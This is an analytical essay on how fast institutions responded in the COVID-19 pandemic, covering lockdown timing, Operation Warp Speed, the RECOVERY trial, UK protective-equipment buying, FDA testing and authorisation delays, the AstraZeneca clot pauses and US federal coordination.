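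The economist David Paton, writing in UnHerd (2025), cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and calls a 48% cut from acting one week earlier "simply not credible". But the 3% is the average effect of stricter rules compared with lighter ones, whereas the 48% is the estimated effect of introducing all the measures earlier, while infections were growing exponentially. Paton also cites a study in *Health Economics* which found that countries that acted earlier did not have lower excess deaths. That study bears more directly on timing, but countries are difficult to compare because the virus did not reach them all at the same time.

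Acting a week earlier would very probably have saved thousands of lives in England. The figure of 23,000 is a reasonable central estimate if all the measures had started a week earlier, but it is too high if only the lockdown had.

### False alarms and a gamble that paid off

The same rule should protect officials who prepare for a disaster that never comes. In early 1976, a new swine influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine that autumn. The virus never spread beyond the base, but the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government stopped the programme in December.

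The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme was a fiasco judged by its outcome, but making the vaccine was defensible given what officials knew. Production takes months, and a pandemic like that of 1918 could have killed over a million Americans. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a government-commissioned review by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, instead criticises officials for tying the decision to make the vaccine to the decision to use it, and for setting no point at which they would reconsider. They could have stockpiled the doses and waited for a second outbreak before using them. This is a better criticism because it would hold even if the pandemic had arrived.

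The 2009 influenza pandemic led to a similar dispute. The UK planned for up to 65,000 deaths, spent about £1.2 billion and recorded 457 deaths. A report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the WHO and national governments of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the British response in 2010, found it proportionate on the evidence available. She criticised the lack of a break clause in one of the vaccine contracts, a weakness similar to that of 1976, when officials had also made the programme hard to stop.

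A risky decision can also turn out well. England lifted most of its remaining legal restrictions in July 2021, while the Delta variant was still spreading. The government had serious arguments for doing so. Most adults were vaccinated, and Whitty thought a summer wave would be easier for hospitals than a winter one. When Omicron arrived that winter, ministers again avoided a lockdown. Official modellers had projected that hospitals would come under serious pressure without stringent measures, but Wood and colleagues show that the number of patients stayed far below those projections.

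Wood's team takes this as evidence that the models were never properly tested. That may be right, but it does not show that the decision was safe when ministers made it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the four governments' decisions after mid-2021 "had an element of risk", and that weaker vaccines, or an Omicron variant as severe as its predecessors, would have led to disaster. The inquiry deserves credit for noting a risk that never materialised. But "an element of risk" is a mild phrase for a possible disaster, and it is hard to believe the inquiry would have chosen it if the hospitals had filled up.

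## Which institutions moved fast, and which stalled?

In March 2020, British researchers were starting one of the most useful clinical trials of the pandemic while ministers were acting late. We can crudely compare how fast institutions moved by counting the days from a trigger, an event that gave them a clear reason to act, to their first useful action.

The dates below for protective equipment, stock records and contact tracing come from Hallett's *Module 5 Report* (2026), the UK inquiry's volume on procurement. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* dates the design of Moderna's vaccine. The dates for the American vaccine programme come from *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) and *COVID-19 Vaccines*, both by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The dates for RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments, come from *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*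 and The Biomedical Scientist's *Which drugs work*.

| Task | Trigger (2020) | Action (2020) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA vaccine design | China shares the genome, 11 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's sequence, 13 January | 2 |
| US central bank | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, 11 March | Interest rates cut to near zero, 15 March | 4 |
| US relief package | Same | CARES Act becomes law, 27 March | 16 |
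| RECOVERY | Researchers write the protocol, 10 March | First patient, 19 March | 9 |
| | | Dexamethasone result, 16 June | 98 |
| Operation Warp Speed | Launch, 15 May | First bulk vaccine orders, July | 47–77 |
| Protective equipment, UK | Emergency supply contracts activated, 31 January | First new pandemic contract, 22 March | 51 |
| | | Supply stable, by 1 June | 122 |
| Stock records, England | Same | Officials can follow stock in and out, June | 122 or more |
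| Mass contact tracing, England | WHO declares an emergency, 30 January | NHS Test and Trace starts, 28 May | 119 |
| Autumn lockdown, England | SAGE proposes a short lockdown, 21 September | Lockdown, 5 November | 45 |

These numbers depend heavily on which event we count from. Operation Warp Speed looks fast when measured from its own launch, but it launched 125 days after China shared the virus's genome. RECOVERY's count starts only when its founders began writing the protocol. The gaps between institutions are still large enough to need explaining.

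### Vaccines before the results

An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells. The recipient's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Developers can adapt such a vaccine to a new virus by changing the instructions, so they need the virus's genome but not a sample of it. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine 63 days after the company and the US National Institutes of Health finalised its sequence.

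Those two days depended on years of earlier work. Researchers studying MERS, a related coronavirus disease, had already learned how to hold the spike protein in a useful shape. The US military's research agency awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its mRNA technology. Oxford's vaccine team was already working on human coronaviruses when the new one appeared, according to *Rapid research response to the COVID-19 pandemic*.

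Testing and manufacture took up most of the following eleven months. Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the US health and defence departments, tried to shorten that time. A company normally finishes one stage of development before it pays for the next, because each stage is expensive and shows whether the next is worth attempting. Under Warp Speed, the government took on much of the financial risk of starting stages early.

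Its managers started by choosing six vaccines, two on each of three technologies. This mix raised the chance that at least one vaccine would work. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a one-in-three chance of success. If the six succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 91%. If the two vaccines on each technology always succeeded or failed together, it would be 70%. If all six used one technology and succeeded or failed together, it would be 33%.

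The companies then overlapped stages that usually run in sequence. They started large-scale manufacturing during the trials, combined trial phases, and in some cases ran animal studies alongside human ones. According to GAO, all of them still collected early safety data from small groups before starting large trials.

The US government ordered doses that might never be usable. By November 2020 it had awarded $12.8 billion, less than 1% of the cost of the CARES Act, for vaccine development and an initial 600 million doses. It paid Moderna as the company met milestones, and agreed to add $3 to the price of $12.25 a dose if Moderna obtained emergency authorisation by the end of January 2021. It agreed to pay Pfizer $19.50 a dose, but only after regulators had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered the doses.

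Officials also removed obstacles to production. Factories were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. The government gave 18 supply contracts legal priority over other orders, army engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, and diplomats sped up visas for technicians. *Maintaining Warp Speed* attributes much of the pace to leaders who could approve the next stage for a product and release the money immediately. It reports that vaccine developers preferred this to the fragmented system the US had used before.

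Operation Warp Speed aimed for 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021. It fell far short, as companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of that month. Even so, Americans received their first injections on 14 December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus.

Warp Speed's contribution to this is harder to judge. Pfizer, whose vaccine was authorised first, took no development money from the programme. A guaranteed order worth $1.95 billion surely made Pfizer's own investment less risky, but the company might well have gone ahead without one. The case for the programme is stronger for Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, and for manufacturing in general.

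### A trial that asked little of hospitals

RECOVERY tested existing drugs on patients in British hospitals. Martin Landray, who led it with Peter Horby at Oxford, told the BMJ (*RECOVERY trial*) that the team wrote the protocol on a Tuesday and applied for ethical approval that Friday. The first patient joined six days later. His colleague Richard Haynes told The Biomedical Scientist that a year or 18 months would be normal for most trials.

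The RECOVERY team saved time at the start by copying the design of ISIS-2, a 1980s heart-attack trial that had enrolled about 17,000 patients by making almost no extra work for hospitals. RECOVERY's protocol ran to 20 pages, according to Forge Press' *Godspeed*, with a two-page consent form for patients and a one-page form for clinicians. Doctors took no extra samples, and the main outcome was whether the patient had died within 28 days, which needs little interpretation.

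The RECOVERY trial could test several drugs at once, and researchers could add or drop a drug without starting again. Every drug was compared with the same group of patients on usual care, so it made sense to make that group larger. If k treatments share one control group, the comparisons are most precise when the control group is √k times the size of each treatment group. RECOVERY began with four drugs and a control group twice the size of each treatment group.

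The hospitals were ready because the National Health Service already had a research network that included research nurses. The chief medical officers of the UK's four nations wrote to doctors asking them, where possible, to give unproven treatments only within a trial. According to the James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform*, doctors in many other countries added such drugs to local guidelines instead, which made it harder to find out whether the drugs worked.

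By 8 June the RECOVERY trial had enrolled 11,303 patients at 176 hospitals. Results announced eight days later showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Among patients on ventilators, 29% of those who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41% of those who did not, so the drug prevented one death for roughly every eight ventilated patients treated. The trial also found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were already prescribing.

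Solidarity, the WHO's similar trial, did not pass 14,000 patients until January 2021. It involved over 400 hospitals in more than 30 countries, while RECOVERY dealt with one health service and one set of regulators. Britain's large epidemic also helped RECOVERY, because a country that had contained the virus could not have tested treatments so quickly.

### Emergency money

The US Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate to near zero on 15 March 2020 and announced at least $700 billion of bond purchases. Markets remained under strain until the Fed removed the limit on purchases on 23 March. The European Central Bank announced a €750 billion programme on 18 March. Central banks could move fast because a small committee can make such decisions, their traders buy bonds every day, and many of the plans dated from the 2008 financial crisis.

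The Federal Reserve was much slower when it had to build something new. In March it promised a scheme for lending to medium-sized businesses, but it didn't buy the first loans until July, and it lent only about $17.5 billion of a possible $600 billion. It had the same leaders and plenty of money, but no existing way to reach those firms.

Fiscal support followed the same pattern. On 20 March the UK government promised to pay 80% of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, and it began taking claims on 20 April. The tax office already received payroll data each time an employer paid its staff. Many people who had just changed jobs were missing from the records and missed out on the support. In the United States, many states' computers could not easily calculate a percentage of each person's lost wages, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, which gave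 many recipients more than they had earned at work.

### Equipment, records and tracing

The UK had designed its stockpile of protective equipment for a 15-week influenza wave, and only for hospitals. In January 2020 England held 3.8 million masks, but officials expected only 1.3 million to be usable by April. In June 2019 advisers had recommended buying 20 million gowns. The board responsible discussed this in October, and buying began in February 2020.

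The fallback was a set of contracts with suppliers who had promised to deliver in an emergency. When the NHS's purchasing company activated them on 31 January, the suppliers could not deliver, because countries around the world wanted the same goods, most of which came from China. Hallett found no backup plan. Between March and June the health department built a new buying operation and spent £8.6 billion.

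Its buyers did not know how much equipment hospitals had or how fast they were using it, so they assumed hospitals had none. They recorded offers in a single spreadsheet that grew to about 1.4 million pieces of information. Officials could not track stock in and out of the warehouses until June, when most of the buying was over.

The UK was similarly unprepared for contact tracing. After a 2016 exercise on MERS, officials recommended a briefing paper on how South Korea had handled the disease, but nobody completed it. England gave up tracing in the community on 12 March 2020, and on 18 March the UK could process only about 2,000 to 3,000 tests a day. (The American testing failure had other causes, mainly regulatory.) NHS Test and Trace started on 28 May and spent more than £25 billion on equipment and services. In September, SAGE judged that the system was having only a marginal effect on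 transmission.

### The second delay

Poor data partly excuse the late lockdown of March 2020, but not the delay that autumn. By then the national statistics office was testing random samples of the population, and its survey showed infections in England rising from about 1 person in 500 in mid-September to 1 in 90 at the end of October.

On 21 September, SAGE included a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown in a list of measures to consider immediately. The government made pubs close earlier at night and later introduced local tiers of restrictions, but did not lock England down until 5 November. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened that lockdown or perhaps avoided it. None of the UK's four governments had planned much for a second wave. Northern Ireland's divided ministers chose four weeks of restrictions, although their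 advisers had called for six.

Measured by growth in infections, the autumn and spring delays were about equally serious. The autumn delay was longer, but the virus was spreading more slowly. The survey figures imply a doubling time of about 17 days, so infections grew roughly sixfold in the 45 days between SAGE's proposal and the lockdown. In March, with a three-day doubling time, they grew fivefold in a week.

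Ministers had an argument for waiting, but even a short delay in infections would have been very valuable while several vaccines were in large trials, although nobody knew yet whether they would work. England also locked down in the end, at a higher level of infection. In support of waiting, cases had grown more slowly than in the scenario Vallance showed the public on 21 September. In that scenario, cases doubled every week and reached about 50,000 a day by mid-October, and the actual number was less than half that. A short lockdown might also have delayed infections only briefly. Wales had one from 23 October to 9 November, and cases were rising again within weeks.

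### Five explanations

A few cases, chosen partly because they were already famous for speed or delay, can show where an explanation fails, but they cannot establish which of several causes mattered most.

Assets built beforehand explain more of the difference in speed than anything else. Vaccine designers, the RECOVERY trial, central banks and the British tax office all adapted something that already worked, while the Federal Reserve's lending scheme was slow because it had nothing to adapt. The equipment stockpile was also built beforehand, but it failed because it was the wrong size, partly out of date, and stored in one warehouse that an NHS official called "effectively a deep-freeze". Ministers also did not act in the autumn, even though they had the infection survey.

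Having someone clearly in charge helped Warp Speed, whereas four layers of officials and contractors shared responsibility for the British stockpile. But the decision on whether to lock down England was clearly the prime minister's, and one hesitant leader can delay the whole response. Test and Trace also had a named head, but she could not approve large spending without the Treasury.

Committing money before knowing whether a project will succeed explains less of the difference in speed than people often assume. The RECOVERY trial started with a grant of about £2 million. The UK health department paid for protective equipment in advance and took large risks, but only after the market had broken down. Sanofi received a $1.8 billion award from Operation Warp Speed and had not begun its final trial by March 2021. Money speeds up a project when the next step is known and expensive, such as building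 a vaccine factory.

A single measurable goal can help or mislead. The RECOVERY trial measured deaths within 28 days, the outcome its doctors cared about. The health secretary's target of 100,000 tests a day by the end of April 2020 expanded laboratories quickly, but he met it by counting test kits as soon as they were posted. The number of daily tests is also a poor measure of whether infected people's contacts stay at home.

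Institutions often moved fast when a few people could do the work, as in designing a vaccine or buying bonds, and stalled when they needed millions to cooperate, as in tracing and lockdowns. This does not explain the shortage of protective equipment, since supplying it required no change in public behaviour. The RECOVERY trial depended on thousands of staff and patients but was still fast, because each of them had to do so little.

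### What the speed cost

The UK's governments spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment, and Hallett found that almost £10 billion of it was wasted. Some surplus was reasonable. If running short does ten times as much harm per item as having too much, a buyer should order until the chance of running short is 1 in 11, which will usually leave a surplus. The less a buyer knows about demand, the larger that surplus has to be. Much of the waste therefore came from missing stock records and from having to buy while prices were rising daily.

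The purchasing was also unfair. Officials set up a "High Priority Lane" for offers referred by ministers, MPs and other senior figures. Offers in this lane won 117 of the health department's 374 contracts for protective equipment and 49% of the spending. Only 11% of the lane's contracts were directly with manufacturers, compared with 28% of the others, and its average prices were higher. The data are incomplete, and early purchases would have cost more anyway. The High Court ruled the lane unlawful in 2022. Hallett later found no corruption in the final awards but did find favourable treatment.

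The VIP lane probably did not save time. The department assigned some of its most experienced buyers to it, and according to an internal update in April 2020, VIP cases were "obstructing progress of more viable opportunities" with larger manufacturers.

Fraud seems to have cost far less than surplus stock. The department estimated that it lost £256 million to fraud on protective equipment, and it had recovered about a quarter of that by December 2024. The true loss may be higher, since the department has proposed dropping £762 million of claims against suppliers that it has little chance of winning, and some of those may involve fraud. Staff often had a day or two to check a supplier, and from April 2020 as little as four hours for a promising offer.

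Relief payments were more exposed to fraud. The inspector general of the US Small Business Administration estimated in 2023 that more than $200 billion of the agency's pandemic loans and grants, at least 17% of the total, had gone to potentially fraudulent recipients. The agency put the likely fraud at $36 billion, arguing that many of the suspicious cases would prove legitimate. By either estimate, the losses came largely from a decision to pay first and check later. Slower payments would also have harmed businesses that were within weeks of closing.

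## Did regulators weigh the harm of waiting?

Relief agencies paid first and checked later, but medicines regulators normally keep a product off the market until its maker shows that it works and is reasonably safe. In an epidemic, people keep catching the disease while the regulator checks, so waiting can also kill people.

### Why waiting feels safer

Omission bias is the tendency to treat harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes how Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested for it in 1990 with imaginary vaccination decisions. Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. A parent who cared only about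 the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most people's limit was well below 9, and the average in this group was about 5. A parent with a limit of 5 would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 children in 10,000, leaving the child with a 10 in 10,000 risk of dying from the flu.

In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov, Baron and Sunstein (2012) found that people were much less reluctant to vaccinate when told that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. People were more reluctant when only a particular group of children was at risk from the vaccine but no test could identify them. Both findings matter for the COVID-19 vaccines, because the rare blood clots mostly struck people younger than those the virus killed, and nobody could predict who would get one. Someone who hesitates to move a risk from one group to another may be making a moral judgement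 rather than a mistake. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the experiments show a bias at all.

A regulator can also favour delay without any bias, if its officials fear blame. When they approve something harmful, the victims can be identified and people know whom to blame. *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19* (Faranda, Alberti and colleagues, 2021) reports that in March 2021 Italian authorities investigated health workers for manslaughter after people they had vaccinated died of clots. Prosecutors could not have identified the people who died because an injection came a week late. Weighing the harms more accurately might correct a bias, but an official who fears blame could weigh them correctly and still choose to wait.

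### The tests America did not have

The American testing failure began with a hasty decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant emergency authorisation, which allows a test, drug or vaccine to be used before full approval, on a lower standard of evidence. It authorised the CDC's coronavirus test on 4 February 2020, a day after receiving the complete application. Within a week, public laboratories were reporting that the kit did not work.

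*CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, describes what went wrong with the kits. The CDC had assigned the test to a research laboratory with two or three scientists. Its leader asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. Under pressure to hurry, a second CDC laboratory made the test's ingredients and synthetic viral material at the same time, which it normally avoided because of the risk of contamination. The CDC sent out the kits before completing quality control. NPR's *CDC Report*, based on an internal review, adds that laboratory officials knew the kit had a high failure rate and sent it anyway.

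A faulty kit would have mattered less if other laboratories could have used their own tests. Hospital and university laboratories often use tests they have developed without FDA review, but once the government had declared an emergency, they needed authorisation for a coronavirus test. Many did not know that they could apply. To get authorisation, laboratories had to check their tests on samples that were hard to find. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) reports that, of 226 developers who had tried to obtain such material, 173 said it was at least somewhat challenging.

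The FDA assumed that dozens of public laboratories were using the CDC's test. On 21 February, after media reports suggested otherwise, the CDC told the FDA that only seven were using it and that this met the country's needs. The laboratories' association protested three days later, and the Seattle Flu Study, a research project, began testing its samples without permission. On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories start testing before they applied for permission. Nineteen days had passed since the CDC first told the FDA about the faulty kits, enough time for an epidemic that doubles every three days to grow about 80-fold.

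The FDA did not weigh the harm of waiting and then accept it, because for most of February it did not know how little testing there was. The federal government also had no plan for a failure of the CDC's test.

In March the FDA went to the other extreme with antibody tests, which look for past infection. It let companies sell them without authorisation, and by the end of April 164 commercial tests were on the market. Some performed badly, and on 4 May the FDA began requiring companies to apply for authorisation.

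The FDA was slower with rapid home tests and did not authorise one for sale without a prescription until December 2020. The epidemiologist Michael Mina argued that the FDA was judging them as tools for diagnosing patients, when their main use was to stop infectious people from going out. Suppose someone is infectious for six days, and a cheap test detects 70% of infectious people. Two tests in that period would catch 91% of them if the errors were independent, and each result would come within minutes. A more accurate laboratory test helps much less if the result takes three days.

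The FDA's worry about accuracy was reasonable too. If one person in 1,000 is infected and a test wrongly flags 1% of uninfected people, about 14 out of 15 positive results are false. But a second test can identify most of these false positives, and other regulators accepted that risk. German supermarkets were selling home tests by March 2021, and from April the government offered everyone in England two free tests a week. In June the FDA told Americans to stop using the main brand used in the English programme, while the British regulator reviewed the same concerns and let the programme continue.

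### From trial result to injection

Some scientists wanted to shorten the vaccine trials themselves. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, so they need perhaps a hundred people to learn whether a vaccine works. The bioethicist Nir Eyal and two epidemiologists proposed this in March 2020, and tens of thousands of people volunteered through the campaign group 1Day Sooner. Yet no COVID-19 vaccine went through a challenge trial before authorisation. The first challenge study of the virus began in Britain in March 2021 and did not test a vaccine. Researchers exposed 36 young adults, of whom about half became infected and none became seriously ill.

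The danger to volunteers was a fairly weak reason to refuse trials that deliberately infect them. If the infection kills one in 10,000 healthy people in their twenties, a trial that infects 100 of them has a 1% chance of a death. Society lets people take comparable risks to donate a kidney. In early 2020, though, there was no proven treatment and nobody knew the infection's long-term effects.

A better objection is that challenge trials would have saved less time than their supporters hoped. Researchers first had to manufacture a suitable virus and find a safe dose. Tests on young volunteers could not show whether a vaccine protected older people, and regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people. Pfizer's main trial took only 15 weeks to produce a result, so a challenge trial could probably have saved a few months at most. That would still have mattered a great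 deal before the winter wave, if enough doses had existed.

On 9 November 2020, Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked. Britain authorised it 23 days later, the United States after 32 days and the European Union after 42. The British regulator had been reviewing data in instalments since October. The FDA wanted a median of two months' safety follow-up, which the trial reached in mid-November, and its staff reanalysed data on individual patients. The agency also held a public meeting of outside advisers, but not until 10 December, almost three weeks after Pfizer applied.

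The United States authorised the vaccine nine days after Britain, so Americans were protected up to nine days later than they could have been, which probably led to more deaths. Roughly 20,000 Americans died of COVID-19 during those nine days, but faster authorisation could not have saved them, because the vaccine takes about two weeks to work. Slow delivery caused a longer delay than authorisation did. The US government reached 20 million vaccinations about three weeks after its end-of-December target.

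At the end of December Britain decided to delay second doses for up to 12 weeks so that more people could have a first one. A hundred doses can give 100 people one dose each or 50 people two, so single doses prevent more illness if one dose is more than half as effective as two. Pfizer's trial had found effectiveness of 52% between the doses and 95% after the second, so even on those figures single doses came out slightly ahead, by 52 to 47.5. Britain's vaccine advisers thought 52% was far too low because it included the days before the vaccine started to work. Excluding those days, they estimated about 89%.

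The FDA called such changes premature. Pfizer had not tested a 12-week gap, protection might have faded, and some scientists feared that partial immunity would encourage resistant variants. These were real uncertainties, but keeping to the tested schedule also did harm, because it left millions of people with no dose. In its public statement, the FDA treated that schedule as the safe default, which is consistent with omission bias.

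Britain's gamble on delaying second doses turned out well at first, and later blood tests found that people over 80 produced more antibodies after the longer gap. But against the Delta variant, one Pfizer dose gave about 33% protection from symptomatic illness and two gave 88%, or 44% per dose, so giving two people one dose each now provided less total protection than giving one person both. In May Britain cut the gap to eight weeks for older and vulnerable people.

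### Clots and lost time

In March 2021, doctors in several European countries reported blood clots in people who had just received AstraZeneca's vaccine. By 16 March, 17 EU states had suspended it, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. The first count found 30 cases of clotting in about 5 million recipients, no more than usual, but it did not separate out a rare and dangerous combination of clots and low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. In *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021), the European Medicines Agency, the EU regulator, calculated that it would have expected less than one report among recipients under 50 of the form of clotting that spreads most widely through the body. It had received five, so the alarm was justified. On 18 March the agency said that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks, and most countries resumed using it within days.

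Whether a pause was worth it depended heavily on age. Most of the numbers in the table below come from *Weighing up the potential benefits against risk of harm from COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) by ATAGI, Australia's vaccine advisers, which estimates the deaths that vaccination would prevent over 16 weeks at Europe's infection rate of January 2021. The European Medicines Agency's *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine* gives monthly rates of 886 infections per 100,000 people for that January and 401 for March, so the table multiplies ATAGI's estimates by 401/886 to match March's rate. Deaths from clots are ATAGI's case rates multiplied by an assumed fatality rate of 30%. The last column gives the delay in vaccination that would cause as many deaths as the clots.

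| Age | Clot deaths per 100,000 vaccinated | COVID-19 deaths prevented per 100,000 in 16 weeks | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 0.6 | close to 0 | over 16 weeks |
| 30–39 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 40 days |
| 40–49 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 37 days |
| 50–59 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 14 days |
| 60–69 | 0.4 | 20 | 2 days |
| 70–79 | 0.5 | 78 | 19 hours |
| 80 and over | 0.6 | 332 | 5 hours |

The 30% death rate is deliberately pessimistic. Only 3% of Australian cases had died, and using that figure would make every delay in the last column a tenth as long. The clot rates for people under 50 come from few cases. The table also leaves out infections that vaccinated people would have passed on, and it assumes nobody could get a different vaccine.

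A temporary pause prevents no clots if the same people later get the same vaccine. It is useful only if regulators learn something from it, such as who should have a different vaccine or how doctors should treat the clots. They could have learned this while still vaccinating people over 60, but most of the countries that paused the vaccine did so for everyone. In February, Germany and France gave the vaccine only to people under 65, because the trials had included few older people. By the end of March, both had reversed this and were giving it only to older people.

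Still, a short pause directly causes few deaths if the country catches up afterwards. If 500,000 people in their sixties and seventies got their injections five days late, the table implies about 11 extra deaths. Many more people die if the vaccine stays out of use. Faranda and colleagues modelled a complete stop in a campaign of 100,000 injections a day and estimated about 9,000 extra COVID-19 deaths in Italy and 1,200 in France, compared with at most about 300 deaths from clots in each country. Their calculation was rough and ignored all other vaccines.

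*Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria* (Tran Kiem, Andronico and colleagues, 2021) used a more realistic French model that allowed for other vaccines and covered May to September 2021. In the model, giving AstraZeneca's vaccine only to people aged 55 and over would prevent 355 deaths in that group and cause three. Offering it to all adults would prevent four deaths among those aged 18 to 29 and cause 12. These results support the age limits that many European countries adopted in April. *Utilising the Benefit Risk Assessment of Vaccines (BRAVE) toolkit* (Gonzalez Dorta, Verbeeck and colleagues, 2025) looked back over the whole of 2021 and found that the benefits outweighed the clot risk at every age. It counted prevented infections and hospital admissions as well as prevented deaths, which strengthens the case for vaccinating the young.

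All these comparisons depend on the infection rate staying as assumed. In June 2021 Australia had very little COVID-19, and ATAGI preferred Pfizer's vaccine for everyone under 60. It warned that the situation "could change at any time". Within weeks Delta was spreading through Sydney, and ATAGI urged all adults there to take whichever vaccine they could get.

The American pause was easier to defend. On 13 April 2021 the FDA and CDC recommended suspending Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six of the nearly 7 million recipients, all women aged 18 to 48, developed similar clots. According to figures in *COVID-19, Vaccines, and Thrombotic Events*, every million doses given to women of about that age would prevent six COVID-19 deaths and cause seven cases of clotting. Not all of those cases would be fatal, so the vaccine was probably still better than no vaccine. But most Americans could get Pfizer's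 or Moderna's instead, and the pause lasted ten days.

### The case for caution

Regulators had good reasons to distrust early data. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for emergency use in hospital patients on little evidence, and withdrew the authorisation in June. In August it authorised blood plasma from recovered patients, and its commissioner had to apologise for exaggerating the benefit. The RECOVERY trial later found that plasma did not reduce deaths. AstraZeneca first reported that its vaccine was 90% effective in volunteers who had received a half dose by mistake, but later evidence did not confirm this.

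Rare side effects are a weaker reason for holding a vaccine back. If clots strike one recipient in 100,000, a trial that vaccinates 20,000 people has only an 18% chance of including even one case. Regulators could find this danger only by releasing the vaccine and monitoring recipients carefully.

Caution may also protect public trust. In September 2020 the Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans would take a vaccine, down from 72% in May, and most feared that officials would approve one too soon. A public meeting and a few weeks of checking may have persuaded more people to get vaccinated than they delayed, though nobody can measure that directly.

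Critics of the pauses predicted the opposite, that suspending one vaccine would frighten people away from all of them. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 European countries that paused the vaccine with nine that did not. Uptake of first doses was 0.5% lower in the countries that paused, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the comparison could easily have missed some damage. Vaccines were scarce that spring, so a country could use every dose even if fewer people were willing to take one, although the study did adjust for supply. People in the other nine countries had also heard about the pauses, which may have reduced uptake there too.

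In a survey in and around Luxembourg, willingness to be vaccinated was falling fast until the European regulator's statement of 18 March, then jumped by almost 50 percentage points (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022, *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions*). That estimate rests on about 130 people who answered close to the announcement, and the true effect could plausibly have been half as large. It suggests that a clear verdict can repair much of the harm, at least to people's stated willingness to be vaccinated.

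The reputation of AstraZeneca's own vaccine suffered longer-lasting damage. A YouGov poll from the week of the pauses found that people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain were more likely to call it unsafe than safe. In May and June France used only 30,000 to 50,000 doses a day, at most half of what Tran Kiem and colleagues had assumed, while use of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines rose. Europeans could switch to other vaccines, but many poorer countries had few alternatives. The Democratic Republic of Congo postponed its campaign because of the European suspensions, and later gave back 1.3 million of its 1.7 million doses because it could not use them before they expired.

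## Why could governments not coordinate, at home or with each other?

When European governments suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine, the Democratic Republic of Congo postponed its own vaccination campaign, and no European regulator was accountable for the result. Many pandemic decisions similarly affected people outside the decision-maker's responsibility. Governments can address this by giving one body the power to decide for everyone, or by agreeing in advance who does what. In 2020 the United States and the United Kingdom managed neither for long, and cooperation between countries was even weaker.

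### Who led the American response

In the United States, the states hold most of the power to close schools and businesses. The federal government controls the borders, authorises tests and medicines, and holds the Strategic National Stockpile, a reserve of medical supplies. On 13 April 2020 President Donald Trump said that his authority over reopening the country was "total". Three days later he told the governors that they would decide, as was already the case under the law.

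Leadership of the US federal response changed twice in a month. Official plans put the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in charge. On 26 February the White House put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of its task force, and on 18 March Trump ordered FEMA, the disaster agency, to take over the response the next day. A report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) describes these changes. The health secretary and the head of the CDC heard about Pence's appointment only shortly before the public did. The official who led HHS's response learned of his role from a news report, and the task force later excluded him from its meetings. FEMA had never led the response to an infectious disease, and no pandemic plan had considered that it might.

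The switch to FEMA made some sense, since FEMA knows how to move goods in an emergency, and officials told the committee that things eventually improved. But FEMA normally supports states that manage their own disasters, and after a hurricane most of the country can still send help. In 2020 every state needed help at once, so FEMA had to ration it.

FEMA was badly equipped to coordinate the distribution of medical supplies. *Lessons Learned from FEMA's Initial Response to COVID-19* (2021), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that 9% of the requests in FEMA's system between January and March were duplicates, which made demand look higher than it was. One state asked for 6 million N95 masks. FEMA approved 4.5 million and recorded delivering 1.4 million, and its officials could not tell the auditors what had happened to the rest. The agency had a written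 process for allocating ventilators but none for protective equipment.

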